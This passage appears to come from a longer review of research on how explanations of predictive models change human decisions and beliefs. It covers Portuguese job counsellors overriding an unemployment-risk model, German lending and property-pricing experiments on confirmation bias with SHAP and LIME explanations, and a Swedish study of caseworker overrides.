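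The researchers' reading would clearly be wrong for one feature in the 2022 analysis, the minimum-income benefit. People who received it were much more likely than others to get a high *final* rating, yet it is also on the list of features that led counsellors to lower the model's rating. It would be odd to conclude that counsellors expected these people to find work faster than others. The pattern may be partly mechanical, because a counsellor can only lower a high rating and only raise a low one. Any feature that the model strongly associates with high risk will therefore tend to go with downward overrides. This probably explains little of the result for the degree, which had little effect on the model's ratings.

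The same pattern could have other causes. Internal rules required the counsellors to also look at an older model's rating, and if that model rated graduates as lower risk, some overrides may have followed it. A counsellor might lower a graduate's rating because they think the graduate doesn't need a training course, whatever the risk. Because the regression pools all the counsellors, a minority with strong views and many overrides could produce most of the effect.

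The overrides show that counsellors systematically considered graduates less at risk than the model did. This is a feature conflict, though its exact kind is uncertain. Asking the counsellors beforehand, as Bauer and colleagues did with investors and estate agents, would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

### What happened when the explanation included the degree

Wan and colleagues then looked at 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high risk. They called a case a conflict if the degree was among the six features in the explanation, or would have been if the centre had received explanations. They counted people without a degree, and graduates whose degree was not among the six features, as ordinary cases. They estimated how often the final rating was correct, holding constant the model's risk score and the quarter of the year.

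In ordinary high-risk cases, counsellors who saw explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those who did not. In conflict cases, they were 13.9 points less accurate. The 10.4-point increase in the gap has a standard error of 3.0 points, so by the usual calculation it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Wan and colleagues suggest that the explanation drew the counsellors' attention to the disputed feature and away from the others, so that they gave the degree too much weight. To see where the losses came from, the researchers ran a second regression that separated the ratings counsellors kept from the ones they overrode. Adding up its terms shows that, in conflict cases without an explanation, overridden ratings were correct less often than kept ones by 43.3 − 27.7 = 15.6 points. With an explanation, two further terms, +4.7 and −16.6 points, widened the gap to 27.5 points.

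| Accuracy of overridden ratings minus kept ratings | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary high-risk cases | −43 points | −39 points |
| Conflict cases | −16 points | −28 points |

Overrides were less accurate than kept ratings in all four groups. But without explanations, the gap was much smaller when counsellors disagreed with the model about the degree. Showing the explanation removed more than half of that advantage.

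These differences are not the harm that overriding did, because the counsellors overrode the ratings of some people and kept the ratings of others. Suppose the model rates 100 graduates as high risk and 64 of them do stay unemployed for a year. A counsellor who always follows the model is right about 64. Now suppose the counsellor overrides 25 of the ratings, either with some knowledge of who will find work or at random:

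| How the counsellor picks the 25 | Correct among the 25 overridden | Correct among the 75 kept | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With some knowledge | 13 (52%) | 52 (69%) | 65 |
| At random | 9 (36%) | 48 (64%) | 57 |

Overridden and kept ratings differ by 17 and 28 points, almost the same as in the experiment. But the overrides increase the number of correct ratings by one in the first row and reduce it by seven in the second.

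The real figures may not resemble these, since Wan and colleagues report differences in accuracy, not its level, and the 64 is invented. If the real figures are similar, counsellors without explanations could tell to some extent which graduates would find work, while those who saw the degree listed as a risk could not. This would fit the idea about attention. Overriding a high rating always means predicting that the person will not be unemployed for a year. So if the centres had similar clients, the explanation can only have made overrides less accurate by changing whose ratings the counsellors overrode.

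### Confidence

The explanation also changed how confident the counsellors were. In conflict cases without an explanation, those who overrode the model were 0.16 points more confident on the five-point scale than those who kept its rating. With an explanation, they were 0.07 points less confident.

Most of this change came from the counsellors who kept the rating, whose confidence was 0.17 higher with the explanation. Their ratings were no more accurate. Their estimated accuracy was 7 points lower, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Among those who overrode the rating, confidence was only 0.06 lower with the explanation. That drop looks larger when compared with ordinary cases, where the confidence of those who overrode was 0.10 higher with an explanation.

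In 2022, Wan and colleagues had already studied confidence in a different way, using ratings of all levels. They first used LASSO to find the seven features that best predicted the counsellors' final ratings, among them age, the minimum-income benefit and earlier long-term unemployment. They treated these as the counsellors' strong beliefs and counted how many of them appeared among the six features in each explanation. Average confidence was:

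| Strong features among the six | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.88 | 3.63 |
| Four or more | 3.73 | 3.77 |

With explanations, confidence was 0.14 higher when four or more features matched than when none did. Without explanations, it was 0.14 lower. Wan and colleagues interpret the 0.28 gap between these two differences as confirmation bias. They warn that counsellors might give more help to one of two people with the same predicted risk only because the explanation for that person looked more familiar.

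The table suggests a slightly different pattern, in which explanations mainly lowered confidence when they contained none of the expected features (from 3.88 to 3.63). When many features matched, counsellors with explanations were hardly more confident than those without (3.77 and 3.73). The effect also shrinks quickly in less extreme comparisons, to only 0.03 when the researchers compared four or more matches with two or fewer.

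The seven features also may not fully represent the counsellors' own beliefs, because they come from final ratings that counsellors gave after seeing the model's advice. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings strictly measure the judgement of "algorithm + human", but assume that this is close to human judgement alone. A match also requires only that the same feature appears on both lists, so an explanation could count as a match even if it gave the feature the opposite effect. The result is good evidence that counsellors became less sure when they saw unusual reasons, but weaker evidence that they favoured reasons that agreed with their own beliefs.

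### Six offices and a pandemic

The experiment had thousands of cases but randomised only six centres. There are 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so a test based on that random choice could not give a probability below 1 in 20, even if the actual choice produced the most extreme result. The 2022 analysis reports much smaller probabilities because its test reshuffled individual cases as if the researchers had randomised each one. The later paper mentions no correction for the grouping of cases within centres.

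If all ratings in one centre were less accurate, this would affect conflict cases and ordinary cases alike, and would cancel out of the 10.4 points. But a difference that affected only graduates could distort the 10.4 points. For example, one of the three centres with explanations might have been in a town where a large employer of graduates had stopped hiring. The centres also varied in size, from 3,743 registrations during the experiment to 13,139. The counsellors in the two groups were similar in age, education, gender and years of service, but differed in how many people they saw each month.

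The timing is also a problem, because even someone who registered in October 2019 spent half of the following year in the pandemic. Final ratings in high-risk cases were about 8 points more accurate for people who registered in the first half of 2020 than for those who registered in late 2019. We would expect this difference if more people stayed unemployed, because high ratings would then be correct more often and downward overrides would be wrong more often.

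The regression removes changes over time that affected everyone equally, but the pandemic may have affected graduates differently. The counsellors had formed their beliefs in earlier years, and an override that was reasonable in 2018 could have been a mistake in 2020. Wan and colleagues limit their conclusion to the period of the experiment. They also say that a conflict could improve decisions if the counsellors had useful information that the model lacked, and that an organisation can't tell in advance whether a conflict will improve decisions or make them worse.

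### How a degree can predict longer unemployment

Neither paper explains why the model linked a degree with a higher risk. IZA World of Labor's *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers* points out that models of this kind do not show the reason for such a link.

One possible reason is that the model's data cover only people who register. Suppose that 1,000 graduates and 1,000 people without a degree learn that they will lose their jobs. Before their old jobs end, 700 of the graduates and 200 of the others find new ones, so they never register. The remaining 300 graduates and 800 others do. A year later, 150 of those graduates (50%) and 320 of those without a degree (40%) are still unemployed.

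| | Graduates | No degree |
|---|---|---|
| Lose their job | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Register as unemployed | 300 | 800 |
| Unemployed for a year | 150 | 320 |
| Risk among all who lose their job | 15% | 32% |
| Risk among those who register | 50% | 40% |

A counsellor who says that a degree protects people from long unemployment is right about people who lose a job as a whole. But among those who register with the employment service, the model correctly links a degree to higher risk, and these are the people the service needs to rate. The degree need not cause the higher risk, because the graduates who register are mostly those who could not find a job in time.

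Counsellors seem not to have noticed the pattern even though they meet registered people every day, perhaps because the service gave them no feedback on the accuracy of their ratings. The illusory-correlation experiments also suggest that people can keep an expectation for a long time even when the cases they see contradict it.

Graduates might also wait longer for a job that suits their qualifications. Another possibility is that some of the outcomes used to train the model were recorded wrongly. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025), a study of the Swedish employment service, cites a manual check in which 20–25% of case files contained a note about a new job or full-time studies that was missing from the registers. The service had trained its algorithm on those registers. If graduates are more likely to find a job on their own and not report it, a model trained on such data would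 overestimate their risk of staying unemployed. There is no evidence on whether this happened in Portugal.

The relation also differs between countries. In Sweden, people with higher education had better predicted prospects, by about 2.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A Swedish counsellor with the same belief about degrees would have agreed with the algorithm.

In the experiment, the high ratings that counsellors without explanations kept were about as accurate in conflict cases as in ordinary ones. So there is no sign that the model exaggerated the risk for these graduates, although the kept ratings are not a random sample. But overrides were about 27 points more accurate in conflict cases than in ordinary ones. Perhaps the model was right about graduates on average, while the counsellors knew something about individual graduates.

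### What caseworkers know that an algorithm does not

The Portuguese model already took the degree into account. A counsellor who lowers a rating because of the degree is therefore replacing the model's estimate of its effect with their own, without adding information. A counsellor does add information when they know something the model's features don't cover, such as a contract the person has signed for next month.

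Job counsellors in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, seem to have valuable information about unemployed people's prospects that the employment service's risk score does not capture. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024) reported this in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, which compared selection for counselling by the algorithm, by counsellors and by the unemployed people themselves. The score is fairly sophisticated; the OECD reports that the Flemish model includes data on what people click on when they search for jobs on the service's website. According to *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (2024), the service has used risk scores only to help staff decide whom to contact first.

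Rambjer objects that such comparisons don't account for the effect of the counsellors' decisions. Suppose a counsellor sends someone to a course and that person soon finds work. The counsellor may have misjudged the person as high risk, or the course may have helped. Researchers can't tell which from the data, because nobody observes how the person would have done without the course. This is called the *selective labels problem*.

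Rambjer's own study covers 130,705 unemployed people and 892 caseworkers in Sweden in 2022. An algorithm with 26 features predicted each person's chance of finding work within six months. It recommended that the person search alone or join a programme, such as job coaching or vocational training. The caseworkers saw the recommendation but neither the score nor any explanation. They did not follow it in 13.5% of cases.

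People booked a time for an online meeting, and the service then assigned a caseworker almost at random, so different caseworkers saw similar people. This allowed Rambjer to deal with the selective labels problem. Some caseworkers let nearly everyone search alone, while others sent more than a quarter to programmes. Among people above a given score, Rambjer plotted how many of those searching alone found work against how often each caseworker chose that option. Extending the line to a caseworker who lets all of them search alone estimates how they would have done without programmes, and so how well the algorithm's selection would have worked.

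The caseworkers did slightly worse than the algorithm. When both let the same share of people search alone, the proportion who found full-time work within six months was 1.3 percentage points lower among those the caseworkers chose. Only 20% of the caseworkers beat the algorithm, although 71% did better than random selection would have. Rambjer also compared caseworkers who often departed from the recommendations with those who rarely did. Departing at the average rate, rather than never, lowered full-time employment after six months by 1.4 percentage points. The estimated effect after a year was smaller and could have been due to chance.

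Caseworkers did not beat this algorithm, even though it was not a good one. It classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification, and the service replaced it in April 2023.

But some of the overrides in that average were much better than others. Caseworkers had to record a reason when the algorithm recommended coaching and they chose something else. For people whom caseworkers let search alone, Rambjer compared the share who found work with a benchmark of about 56%, the share expected to find work if everyone in the study had searched alone.

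| Recorded reason | People | Found work, compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Already has some work or will start a job soon | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| Caseworker expects the person to find work | 502 | +6.8 points |
| Already gets help from an organisation run by employers and unions | 295 | −16.5 points |
| Sits on the board of a company | 448 | −17.5 points |
| Person declines the programme | 195 | −32.0 points |

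The best overrides were based on a fact the algorithm did not have, namely that the person already had work or was about to start. Caseworkers' general judgement that someone would find a job was better than chance, but much less informative. Rambjer treats this result with caution because only 47 caseworkers gave this reason, and the people concerned had already been unemployed for at least six months.

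The other three reasons are not predictions. A caseworker who accepts that someone doesn't want coaching has not necessarily misjudged the person's prospects. This also makes the Portuguese results harder to interpret, because those counsellors did not record their reasons and some of their "wrong" ratings may have had a purpose other than prediction.

The Swedish data also contain something like a feature conflict over immigration. The algorithm recommended programmes to 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives, and Rambjer estimates that the difference in their prospects did not justify most of this gap. Caseworkers nearly closed it, mainly by raising the share of natives sent to programmes to 12.7%. This was a move in the right direction, though they may never have known how the algorithm used immigrant status. Yet caseworkers can correct an algorithm's treatment of a group and still choose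 the wrong people within it. Their departures from the recommendations lowered natives' employment after six months and had no clear effect on immigrants' employment.

### Four proposals for better communication

Wan and colleagues conclude that showing people what a model does is not enough when they disagree with it, because this explains neither why the model makes its predictions nor why people believe otherwise. They propose four conditions for better communication.

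The first is *understanding*. Counsellors should learn how the developers trained the model and what might explain its more surprising associations, such as the one between a degree and long-term unemployment, though someone would have to find that explanation first.

Wan and colleagues call the second condition *reciprocity*, meaning that the system should also take in what the counsellor believes. The Swedish requirement to record a reason is a simple step towards this. If many caseworkers report that people already have a job lined up, the developers can add that as a feature.

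The third, *negotiability*, means that the counsellor and the system can exchange arguments and evidence, look for biases and compare how certain each is. The tool in the experiment allowed only one exchange, in which the model gave a rating and the counsellor accepted or replaced it.

The last condition is a *shared reality*, which for Wan and colleagues means that counsellors find out where they and the model each went wrong. In 2022, they similarly recommended showing counsellors people's features together with what later happened to them. They also wanted services to teach counsellors how the model works in general, discourage them from reading explanations as causes, and audit the final decisions as well as the algorithm.

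The experiment tested none of these proposals. Feedback is the most direct remedy for a false belief about graduates, but it would be slow, because counsellors would have to wait a year for each outcome. Even then, if someone with a high rating received help and then found work, counsellors could not tell whether the rating had been wrong.

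## Investors and estate agents whose beliefs were measured before and after

Bauer and colleagues measured people's beliefs more directly than Wan and colleagues, who had to infer job counsellors' beliefs from their overrides. They ran two experiments that recorded people's judgements before, during and after the use of a model. In the first, members of the public played a lending game. In the second, property professionals stated how many euros particular features add to the price of a flat. In each experiment, some participants saw only the model's predictions and others saw the same predictions with a feature attribution, so comparing the two groups shows the effect of the explanation.

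### A lending game

The first experiment had 607 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each round, a participant could keep 10 units of money or invest them with a borrower. After an investment, the borrower held 30 units and could either repay, which left both players with 20, or keep everything. Investing therefore paid off on average if the borrower's chance of repaying was above 50%.

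The borrowers were real people who had made their choice in an earlier study. Participants saw ten traits of each borrower: scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism, competitiveness and patience, plus gender, whether the borrower had younger siblings, and whether the borrower had older siblings.

Participants first made ten decisions alone. They then made 20 decisions with a prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and about half the participants also saw LIME explanations, which showed each trait as a red or green bar. A long red bar meant that the trait counted strongly against repayment. Finally, all participants judged the first ten borrowers again, alone and in a new order. They got no feedback until the end, so they could learn from the model but not from outcomes.

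The researchers estimated the weight participants gave each trait from how the probability of investing changed with it. At the start, participants gave by far the most weight to agreeableness, which hardly mattered in the model. Its average LIME value was 0.03, compared with 0.13 for competitiveness and 0.07 for patience, according to a 2021 working paper by Bauer and colleagues. This was a feature conflict over relevance. Competitiveness and patience caused no such conflict, because participants already tended to avoid competitive borrowers and favour patient ones.

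The explanations changed the weights as follows:

| Trait | In the model | While participants saw explanations | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Strongly against repayment | +240% | +149% |
| Patience | Clearly in favour of repayment | +95% | +59% |
| Agreeableness | Almost irrelevant | −45% | No significant change |

While participants could see the explanations, they followed them on all three traits. Once the explanations were gone, they kept much of the extra weight on competitiveness and patience but went back to relying on agreeableness. Predictions without explanations had no lasting effect on any trait. Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, since participants kept only the lessons that matched their existing beliefs.

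A simpler possibility is that the bar for agreeableness, which was usually short, left little impression once it disappeared. *CoAX* (2026), a study of how people reason with such bars, found that participants often looked only at the largest ones, and quotes one who chose an answer because alcohol had "a very large red bar". Bauer and colleagues also do not report a direct test of whether the lasting change for agreeableness differed from the changes for the other two traits. One lasting change was significant and another was not, but this is weak evidence that the two differed.

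Participants did reduce the weight they gave openness, another trait with short bars, and the reduction lasted. According to the working paper, openness had mattered much less to them to begin with. Perhaps people give up weak beliefs more easily than strong ones, although the published version suggests that participants had less attention left for openness after concentrating on other traits.

### How agreement made decisions worse

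Participants who saw explanations made worse decisions than those who saw only predictions:

| Share of correct decisions | Alone, before | With the model | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and explanation | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The model was right about 69% of the time, so both groups would have done better by always following it. The two groups gave the same estimate of its accuracy, on average about 71%. General distrust of the model therefore does not explain why the group with explanations did worse.

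Much of the loss came from the most competitive borrowers. When the model predicted that one of them would repay, participants who saw explanations refused to invest in 46.5% of cases, compared with 21.2% for participants who did not. For all other borrowers, the refusal rates were much closer, at 23.0% and 19.4%. Competitiveness counted against a borrower both in the model and in participants' beliefs, and this match led to the extra refusals.

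The reason is probably double counting. If the model predicts that a very competitive borrower will repay, it has already lowered its estimate for competitiveness, and the other traits have outweighed that reduction. A participant who sees a long red bar for competitiveness and refuses to invest is counting the trait a second time. The job counsellors who lowered a graduate's rating because of the degree made a similar mistake, except that they and the model disagreed about the feature.

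Nearly all of these refusals were probably wrong, judging by the published figures. With explanations, participants followed 53.5% of the positive predictions for the most competitive borrowers, and 53.5% of their decisions were correct. Without explanations, the two figures were 78.8% and 78.9%. The figures can match only if nearly all of these borrowers repaid. The same calculation gives a repayment rate of about 85% for the other borrowers with positive predictions. So a positive prediction was, if anything, more reliable for a very competitive borrower. But the whole pool had only 50 borrowers, and few can have been both very competitive and predicted to repay.

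The belief about competitiveness also had little support in this pool. Of the most competitive borrowers, 77.4% repaid, compared with 79.8% of the others, so competitiveness alone was a poor reason to refuse a loan. It could still have been informative in combination with other traits, which is how the model used it.

These repayment rates limit what we can conclude from the drop in accuracy. A participant who always invested would have been right almost 79% of the time, more often than the model. Anything that makes people more cautious is therefore likely to make them less accurate here. If most competitive borrowers had kept the money, the same overreaction could have raised accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that an explanation can push people too far in a direction they already favoured, but the size of the drop in accuracy is specific to this pool of borrowers.

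The overreaction also persisted after participants stopped seeing explanations. Before seeing the model, both groups invested with the most competitive borrowers about 56% of the time. Afterwards, the rate was 44.7% for participants who had seen explanations and 54.7% for those who had not. With other borrowers, both groups invested about 68% of the time.

### Estate agents and the green vote

In the second experiment, Bauer and colleagues recruited 153 property professionals through a German industry association. The participants, who had worked in the industry for an average of 13.8 years, estimated listing prices per square metre for real flats that differed in only three features: whether the flat was in Frankfurt or Cologne, whether it had a balcony, and whether the share of Green Party voters in the district was below, at or above the city's average.

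The experts first used sliders to state how much each feature added to or subtracted from the average price of 9,600 euros, up to 2,500 euros either way. They also rated their confidence in these figures from 1 to 5. Next, they priced eight other flats. One group worked alone, another saw a model's predictions, and a third saw both the predictions and SHAP values in euros. All three groups then set the sliders again for the original flats.

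On average, experts moved the sliders by 166 euros when they worked alone, 165 euros when they saw only a predicted price, and 299 euros when they also saw an explanation. The predicted price alone therefore made almost no difference to how much they revised their beliefs about features, but adding an explanation led to larger revisions.

To measure how far each belief moved towards the explanation, the researchers used a simple updating equation:

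posterior = *a* × prior + (1 − *a*) × explanation

The prior is the expert's figure before seeing the model, the posterior is the figure afterwards, and *a* is the weight the expert keeps on the old belief. The explanation's weight is 1 − *a*, which is the same measure as the weight on advice but applied to a belief about a feature instead of a price estimate.

Bauer and colleagues estimated these weights with a regression. They counted an explanation as confirming if it had the same sign as the expert's prior, and as conflicting otherwise. The estimated weight on the explanation was:

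| Expert's confidence in the prior | Conflicting explanation | Confirming explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All levels | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Low (below 4) | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High (4 or 5) | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Explanations that confirmed experts' beliefs influenced them about one and a half times as much as conflicting explanations overall, and about three times as much when the experts were confident in those beliefs. When their confidence was low, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

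Suppose one expert thinks that a high green vote adds 400 euros and a colleague thinks it subtracts 400, and both see a SHAP value of +600. The regression put a weight of about 0.49 on the prior in both situations. Ignoring its smaller terms, the two experts end up here:

- First expert: 0.49 × 400 + 0.47 × 600 = 478 euros
- Colleague: 0.49 × (−400) + 0.30 × 600 = −16 euros

If conflicting explanations changed beliefs as much as confirming ones, the colleague would end up at +86 euros. So if the model is right, the bias leaves the colleague's belief with the wrong sign.

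Bauer and colleagues worry that selective learning could make decisions within an organisation more varied, because employees who start with different beliefs learn different things. But in this example, the gap between the two experts shrinks from 800 to 494 euros. According to these estimates, colleagues still move closer to agreement, but more slowly than they would without the bias.

In the colleague's case, the two weights add up to only 0.79, although the updating equation requires them to add up to 1. The old belief lost more weight than the explanation gained. Some of this shortfall may be ordinary inconsistency, since the groups without explanations did not reproduce their earlier figures exactly either. The equation is a useful but incomplete summary of how people changed their beliefs.

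The definition of a conflict is also crude because it compares only signs. A SHAP value of +50 counts as confirming a belief of +1,000, although the two differ by 950 euros. A slider left at zero has no sign to match, so taken literally, the definition makes any explanation conflict with it. This may partly explain why explanations confirmed only 49.6% of the experts' beliefs, a surprisingly low share for people with so much experience.

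### The same pattern in another city

At the end, each expert priced one more flat, without any aid, in Chemnitz. This is a medium-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different property market, and the model's training data did not include it. In Frankfurt and Cologne, the SHAP values had shown that a high green vote added about 652 euros per square metre and a low one subtracted about 613. The average estimates for Chemnitz were:

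| Green vote in the district | No aid | Opaque predictions | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | €4,752 | €5,141 | €3,140 |
| High | €5,231 | €4,600 | €6,092 |

Experts who had seen explanations gave much lower prices when the green vote was low and higher ones when it was high. The effect came mainly from those who had changed their beliefs about the green vote the most, as one would expect if they were applying what they had just learned. Bauer and colleagues call this a *spillover* because the explanation changed decisions in a market the model did not cover.

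The direction of the spillover is more believable than its size, which is oddly large. The difference between high and low districts was 2,952 euros among experts who had seen explanations, more than twice the 1,265 euros that the SHAP values implied for Frankfurt and Cologne, even though flats in Chemnitz are cheaper. Only about 60 experts had seen explanations, and each priced a single Chemnitz flat, so the averages are imprecise. The result for high districts is also not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

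The experiment does not show that the spillover was an error. A green vote might indicate a desirable neighbourhood in many cities. The researchers found that different features matter most for prices in Chemnitz than in Frankfurt and Cologne, which makes the transfer risky, but they found no significant difference between the groups in how close their estimates were to the actual prices.

People may transfer patterns this readily because an explanation of one case does not show where the pattern stops applying. Participants in *Explanation Navigator* generalised from single applicants because they thought the model treated everyone alike. *Transferable XAI* (2026) describes explanations meant to make such transfers deliberate. In one task, people who have learned how weather and other pollutants affect fine particles in the air must predict the level of coarser particles. The explanation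 lists the effects they have already learned and marks those that need scaling, for example as "1.1 X Bigger". A similar display for estate agents would need data from Chemnitz, but even a note that the model had no such data might have made the agents more careful.

### Would a rational person update this way?

Bauer and colleagues argue that the difference between 0.30 and 0.47 cannot be rational, because someone who follows Bayes' rule would not weigh an explanation by whether it agrees with them. This is true if the person knows how reliable the explanation is. Suppose an expert believes that a high green vote adds 300 euros, and that this belief has a standard deviation (the typical size of an error) of 300 euros. The model's figure is equally imprecise. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, Bayes' rule gives the explanation a weight of

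prior variance / (prior variance + explanation variance) = 300² / (300² + 300²) = 0.5

The model's actual figure appears nowhere in this formula. The expert should move halfway towards +600 and also halfway towards −600.

But the experts did not know how reliable the model was, and nobody gave them feedback. Suppose the expert thinks there is a 50% chance that the model's figure is worthless and could be anything between −2,500 and +2,500 with equal probability. A figure near +600 is then more likely to come from a reliable model, because it is close to what the expert expects, while one near −600 is more likely to be worthless. Bayes' rule now gives:

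| Explanation | Distance from the prior | Chance that the model is reliable | Weight on the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +600 | 300 | 79% | 0.39 |
| −600 | 900 | 33% | 0.17 |
| +1,200 | 900 | 33% | 0.17 |

The last column is half of the one before it, because the expert moves halfway if the model is reliable and not at all otherwise. Even an unbiased expert gives a conflicting explanation less than half the weight of a confirming one. For the same reason, a single contradiction reduced the user's trust in the model by more than half in the earlier example with Bayes' rule. So the asymmetry that Bauer and colleagues found does not by itself show that the experts were irrational.

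The table also suggests how to distinguish rational doubt about the model from confirmation bias. A rational expert with such doubts would weight an explanation by its distance from the prior, whatever its sign. Figures of −600 and +1,200 are equally far from a prior of 300, so they should get the same weight. An expert with confirmation bias would give more weight to +1,200 because, like the prior, it implies that the green vote raises prices. The researchers have the data to make this comparison but do not report it. Their result held under a stricter definition, which counts an explanation as confirming only if it is close to the prior. But this check cannot distinguish bias from rational doubt, since a rational expert would also give more weight to explanations close to the prior.

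The experts' confidence gives a second clue about bias. In the example, an expert who is twice as sure (a standard deviation of 150 euros) should give −600 a weight of only 0.03 and +600 a weight of 0.16 instead of 0.39, because someone who is already sure has less to learn from any source, even one that agrees. Confident experts in the study did give conflicting explanations less weight than unsure ones did (0.15 and 0.34), but they gave confirming explanations the same weight (0.45 in both groups). This is the best evidence of bias in the published figures, but it is not strong, because only 222 answers came with high confidence. The gap in weight between confirming and conflicting explanations was 0.30 for confident answers and 0.11 for the others, and the difference of 0.19 has a standard error of roughly 0.12. A confidence rating of 4 or 5 may also reflect an expert's personality more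 than the precision of the belief.

If experts discount a contradiction because it makes them doubt the model, they should also discount the model's other explanations. An expert who disagrees with the model about balconies should then learn less from it about the green vote. If the cause is confirmation bias, the disagreement about balconies would not affect what the expert learns about the green vote. After the second stage, the researchers asked the experts how much they trusted the model, but they do not report whether trust was lower among those who had seen more conflicts.

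In the working paper, Bauer and colleagues split participants in the lending game by trust, comparing those who guessed that at least 75% of the model's predictions were correct with those who guessed less. The doubters learned almost nothing that lasted, as one would expect of rational people. The trusting participants learned to rely more on competitiveness and patience, but they also went back to relying on agreeableness. If doubts about the model were the only reason for keeping the old belief, these participants should have given it up.

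Even so, the investors had one good reason to keep believing that agreeable people are more likely to repay. They trusted the model's predictions, but a model can predict well without using a trait that matters if other traits carry the same information. A short bar for agreeableness shows that the model hardly used that trait, and investors could accept this without giving up their belief.

### Better tests of bias

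Researchers on political beliefs have faced the same problem for longer, because people who reject a news report may be protecting their opinion or may reasonably doubt the source. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) separated these explanations by first asking people for their median belief about a fact, the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A source then reported either that the true number was higher or that it was lower, and people judged whether the source was truthful. Since they had considered both reports equally likely, neither should have affected their view of the source. But their judgements depended on their politics, on subjects including immigration, crime and climate change.

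This design would work for estate agents. An expert whose median estimate of the green vote's effect is 300 euros should find "more than 300" and "less than 300" equally credible. If experts consistently trusted the message that made the effect larger in the direction they already believed, surprise could not explain that preference.

A second approach is to use Bayes' rule to calculate what each person should believe, then compare that with what they do believe. *Bayesian or biased?* did this for political beliefs and found that people who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the Bayesian benchmark. Calculating this benchmark for the property experts would require also asking them, before the experiment, how likely they thought the model's figures were to be right.

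People also update their beliefs in ways that no amount of doubt about the model can justify. In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) studied people who saw data that could have come from different processes. Bayes' rule requires people to weight each process by its probability, but the most common approach was to pick the process that fitted the data best and ignore the rest.

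With this shortcut, the earlier user who was 90% sure that a feature raises the outcome becomes completely certain if the model's output is "raises", because that output fits best with a reliable model. If the output is "lowers", it fits best with an unreliable model, so the user ignores it and stays at 90%. Bayes' rule gave 98% and 61% respectively. The shortcut therefore means that the user's certainty can rise but not fall. Aina and Schneider found that many participants became more certain regardless of the data. This violates Bayes' rule, because nobody can rationally expect to become more convinced of a particular answer.

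The property experiment could test for this, because the experts rated their confidence again when they set the sliders the second time. If their confidence rose after confirming explanations but did not fall after conflicting ones, that would be hard to defend as rational. The main analysis uses only the first confidence ratings.

### Later evidence on what people learn

Both experiments measured learning within a single session, and the lending game took about 27 minutes. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes stricter conditions for claiming that people have learned from an AI system. People should perform the later task without the system and after some time has passed, and researchers should compare them with others who spent the same time on another activity, such as practising alone. Bauer and colleagues did test people without the system, and the property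 experts who worked alone are a good comparison group. But nobody knows whether the experts still held their new beliefs about the green vote a week later.

Bauer and colleagues suggested in 2023 that people might learn less selectively from *global* explanations, which show how a model uses a feature across all cases. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, a follow-up from the same research group, used such explanations and got a very different result. In its first experiment, 149 German estate agents priced four flats and could leave the pricing of any flat to a model without seeing its prediction. Half of the agents first saw charts of how each feature affected the model's prices.

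The agents overestimated their accuracy. Without the charts, they expected 54% of their prices to be within 10% of the true figure, but 11% were. With the charts, they expected 44%, and 14% were. They also handed over more flats to the model with the charts (54% instead of 41%), and the average error over all flats, whether priced by an agent or the model, fell from about 335,000 to 184,000 euros. It would have been about 114,000 euros if the agents had handed over every flat.

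However, the charts did not make agents better at pricing. To check this, the researchers had agents decide whether to keep or hand over one flat before seeing any of its features, so that they could not choose the flats they were good at pricing. Among agents who kept the flat, those who had seen the charts priced it no better than those who had not. The charts also did not change how agents weighed the features. The improvement came from agents handing over flats that they would have priced badly.

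A second experiment used 30 loans and had 152 participants who worked in finance or insurance, after the researchers excluded those who were inattentive. After seeing the charts, participants rated how similar the model's approach was to their own. Those who saw little similarity became less confident in their own ability, while the confidence of those who saw a lot hardly changed. The job counsellors had also become less sure when an explanation contained none of the features they relied on.

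This result is compatible with the 2023 experiments, in which people learned more from agreement than from contradiction, because beliefs about a feature differ from confidence in one's own ability. A person can lose confidence in their own judgement when a model ignores their favourite feature and still not know what to believe about that feature instead. The follow-up makes one part of the rational account less plausible, because participants did not, on average, respond to the charts by trusting the model less. In both experiments, their estimates of its accuracy were about the same with and without the charts, but their confidence in themselves fell.

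The researchers did not randomly assign similarity, so people who saw little of it may have differed in other ways. On loans that about 80% of people could judge correctly without help, participants' confidence in their own answer was already too low at 70%, and it fell further, to 66%.

Bauer and colleagues also feared that selective learning could strengthen prejudice. In their hypothetical example, recruiters who already believe that women are less productive become more convinced when an explanation shows that being female lowers predicted performance. People can also react in the opposite way. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real loans of 10,000 dollars. They were more likely to override the model's recommendation when an explanation revealed that the model penalised women or non-White borrowers, even though following the recommendation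 would have earned more profit. They may have done so because they objected to unfairness, rather than because the model's use of these features contradicted their beliefs.

When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they wanted to see the predictions but avoided the explanations. The avoidance faded when the researchers hid the borrowers' demographics or presented the explanations as purely financial, which suggests that participants did not want to know whether they were profiting from discrimination. If people can choose whether to see explanations, they may therefore avoid the ones that would trouble them most.

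## Study participants who thought aloud while deciding whether to override

The lending and property experiments recorded how people's beliefs changed, but not how they reasoned when they accepted or rejected a prediction. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people, chosen from 237 volunteers, to think aloud while they decided. Most had graduate degrees, and 42% called themselves experts in machine learning, but they had no special knowledge of the tasks.

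### Two tasks and two kinds of explanation

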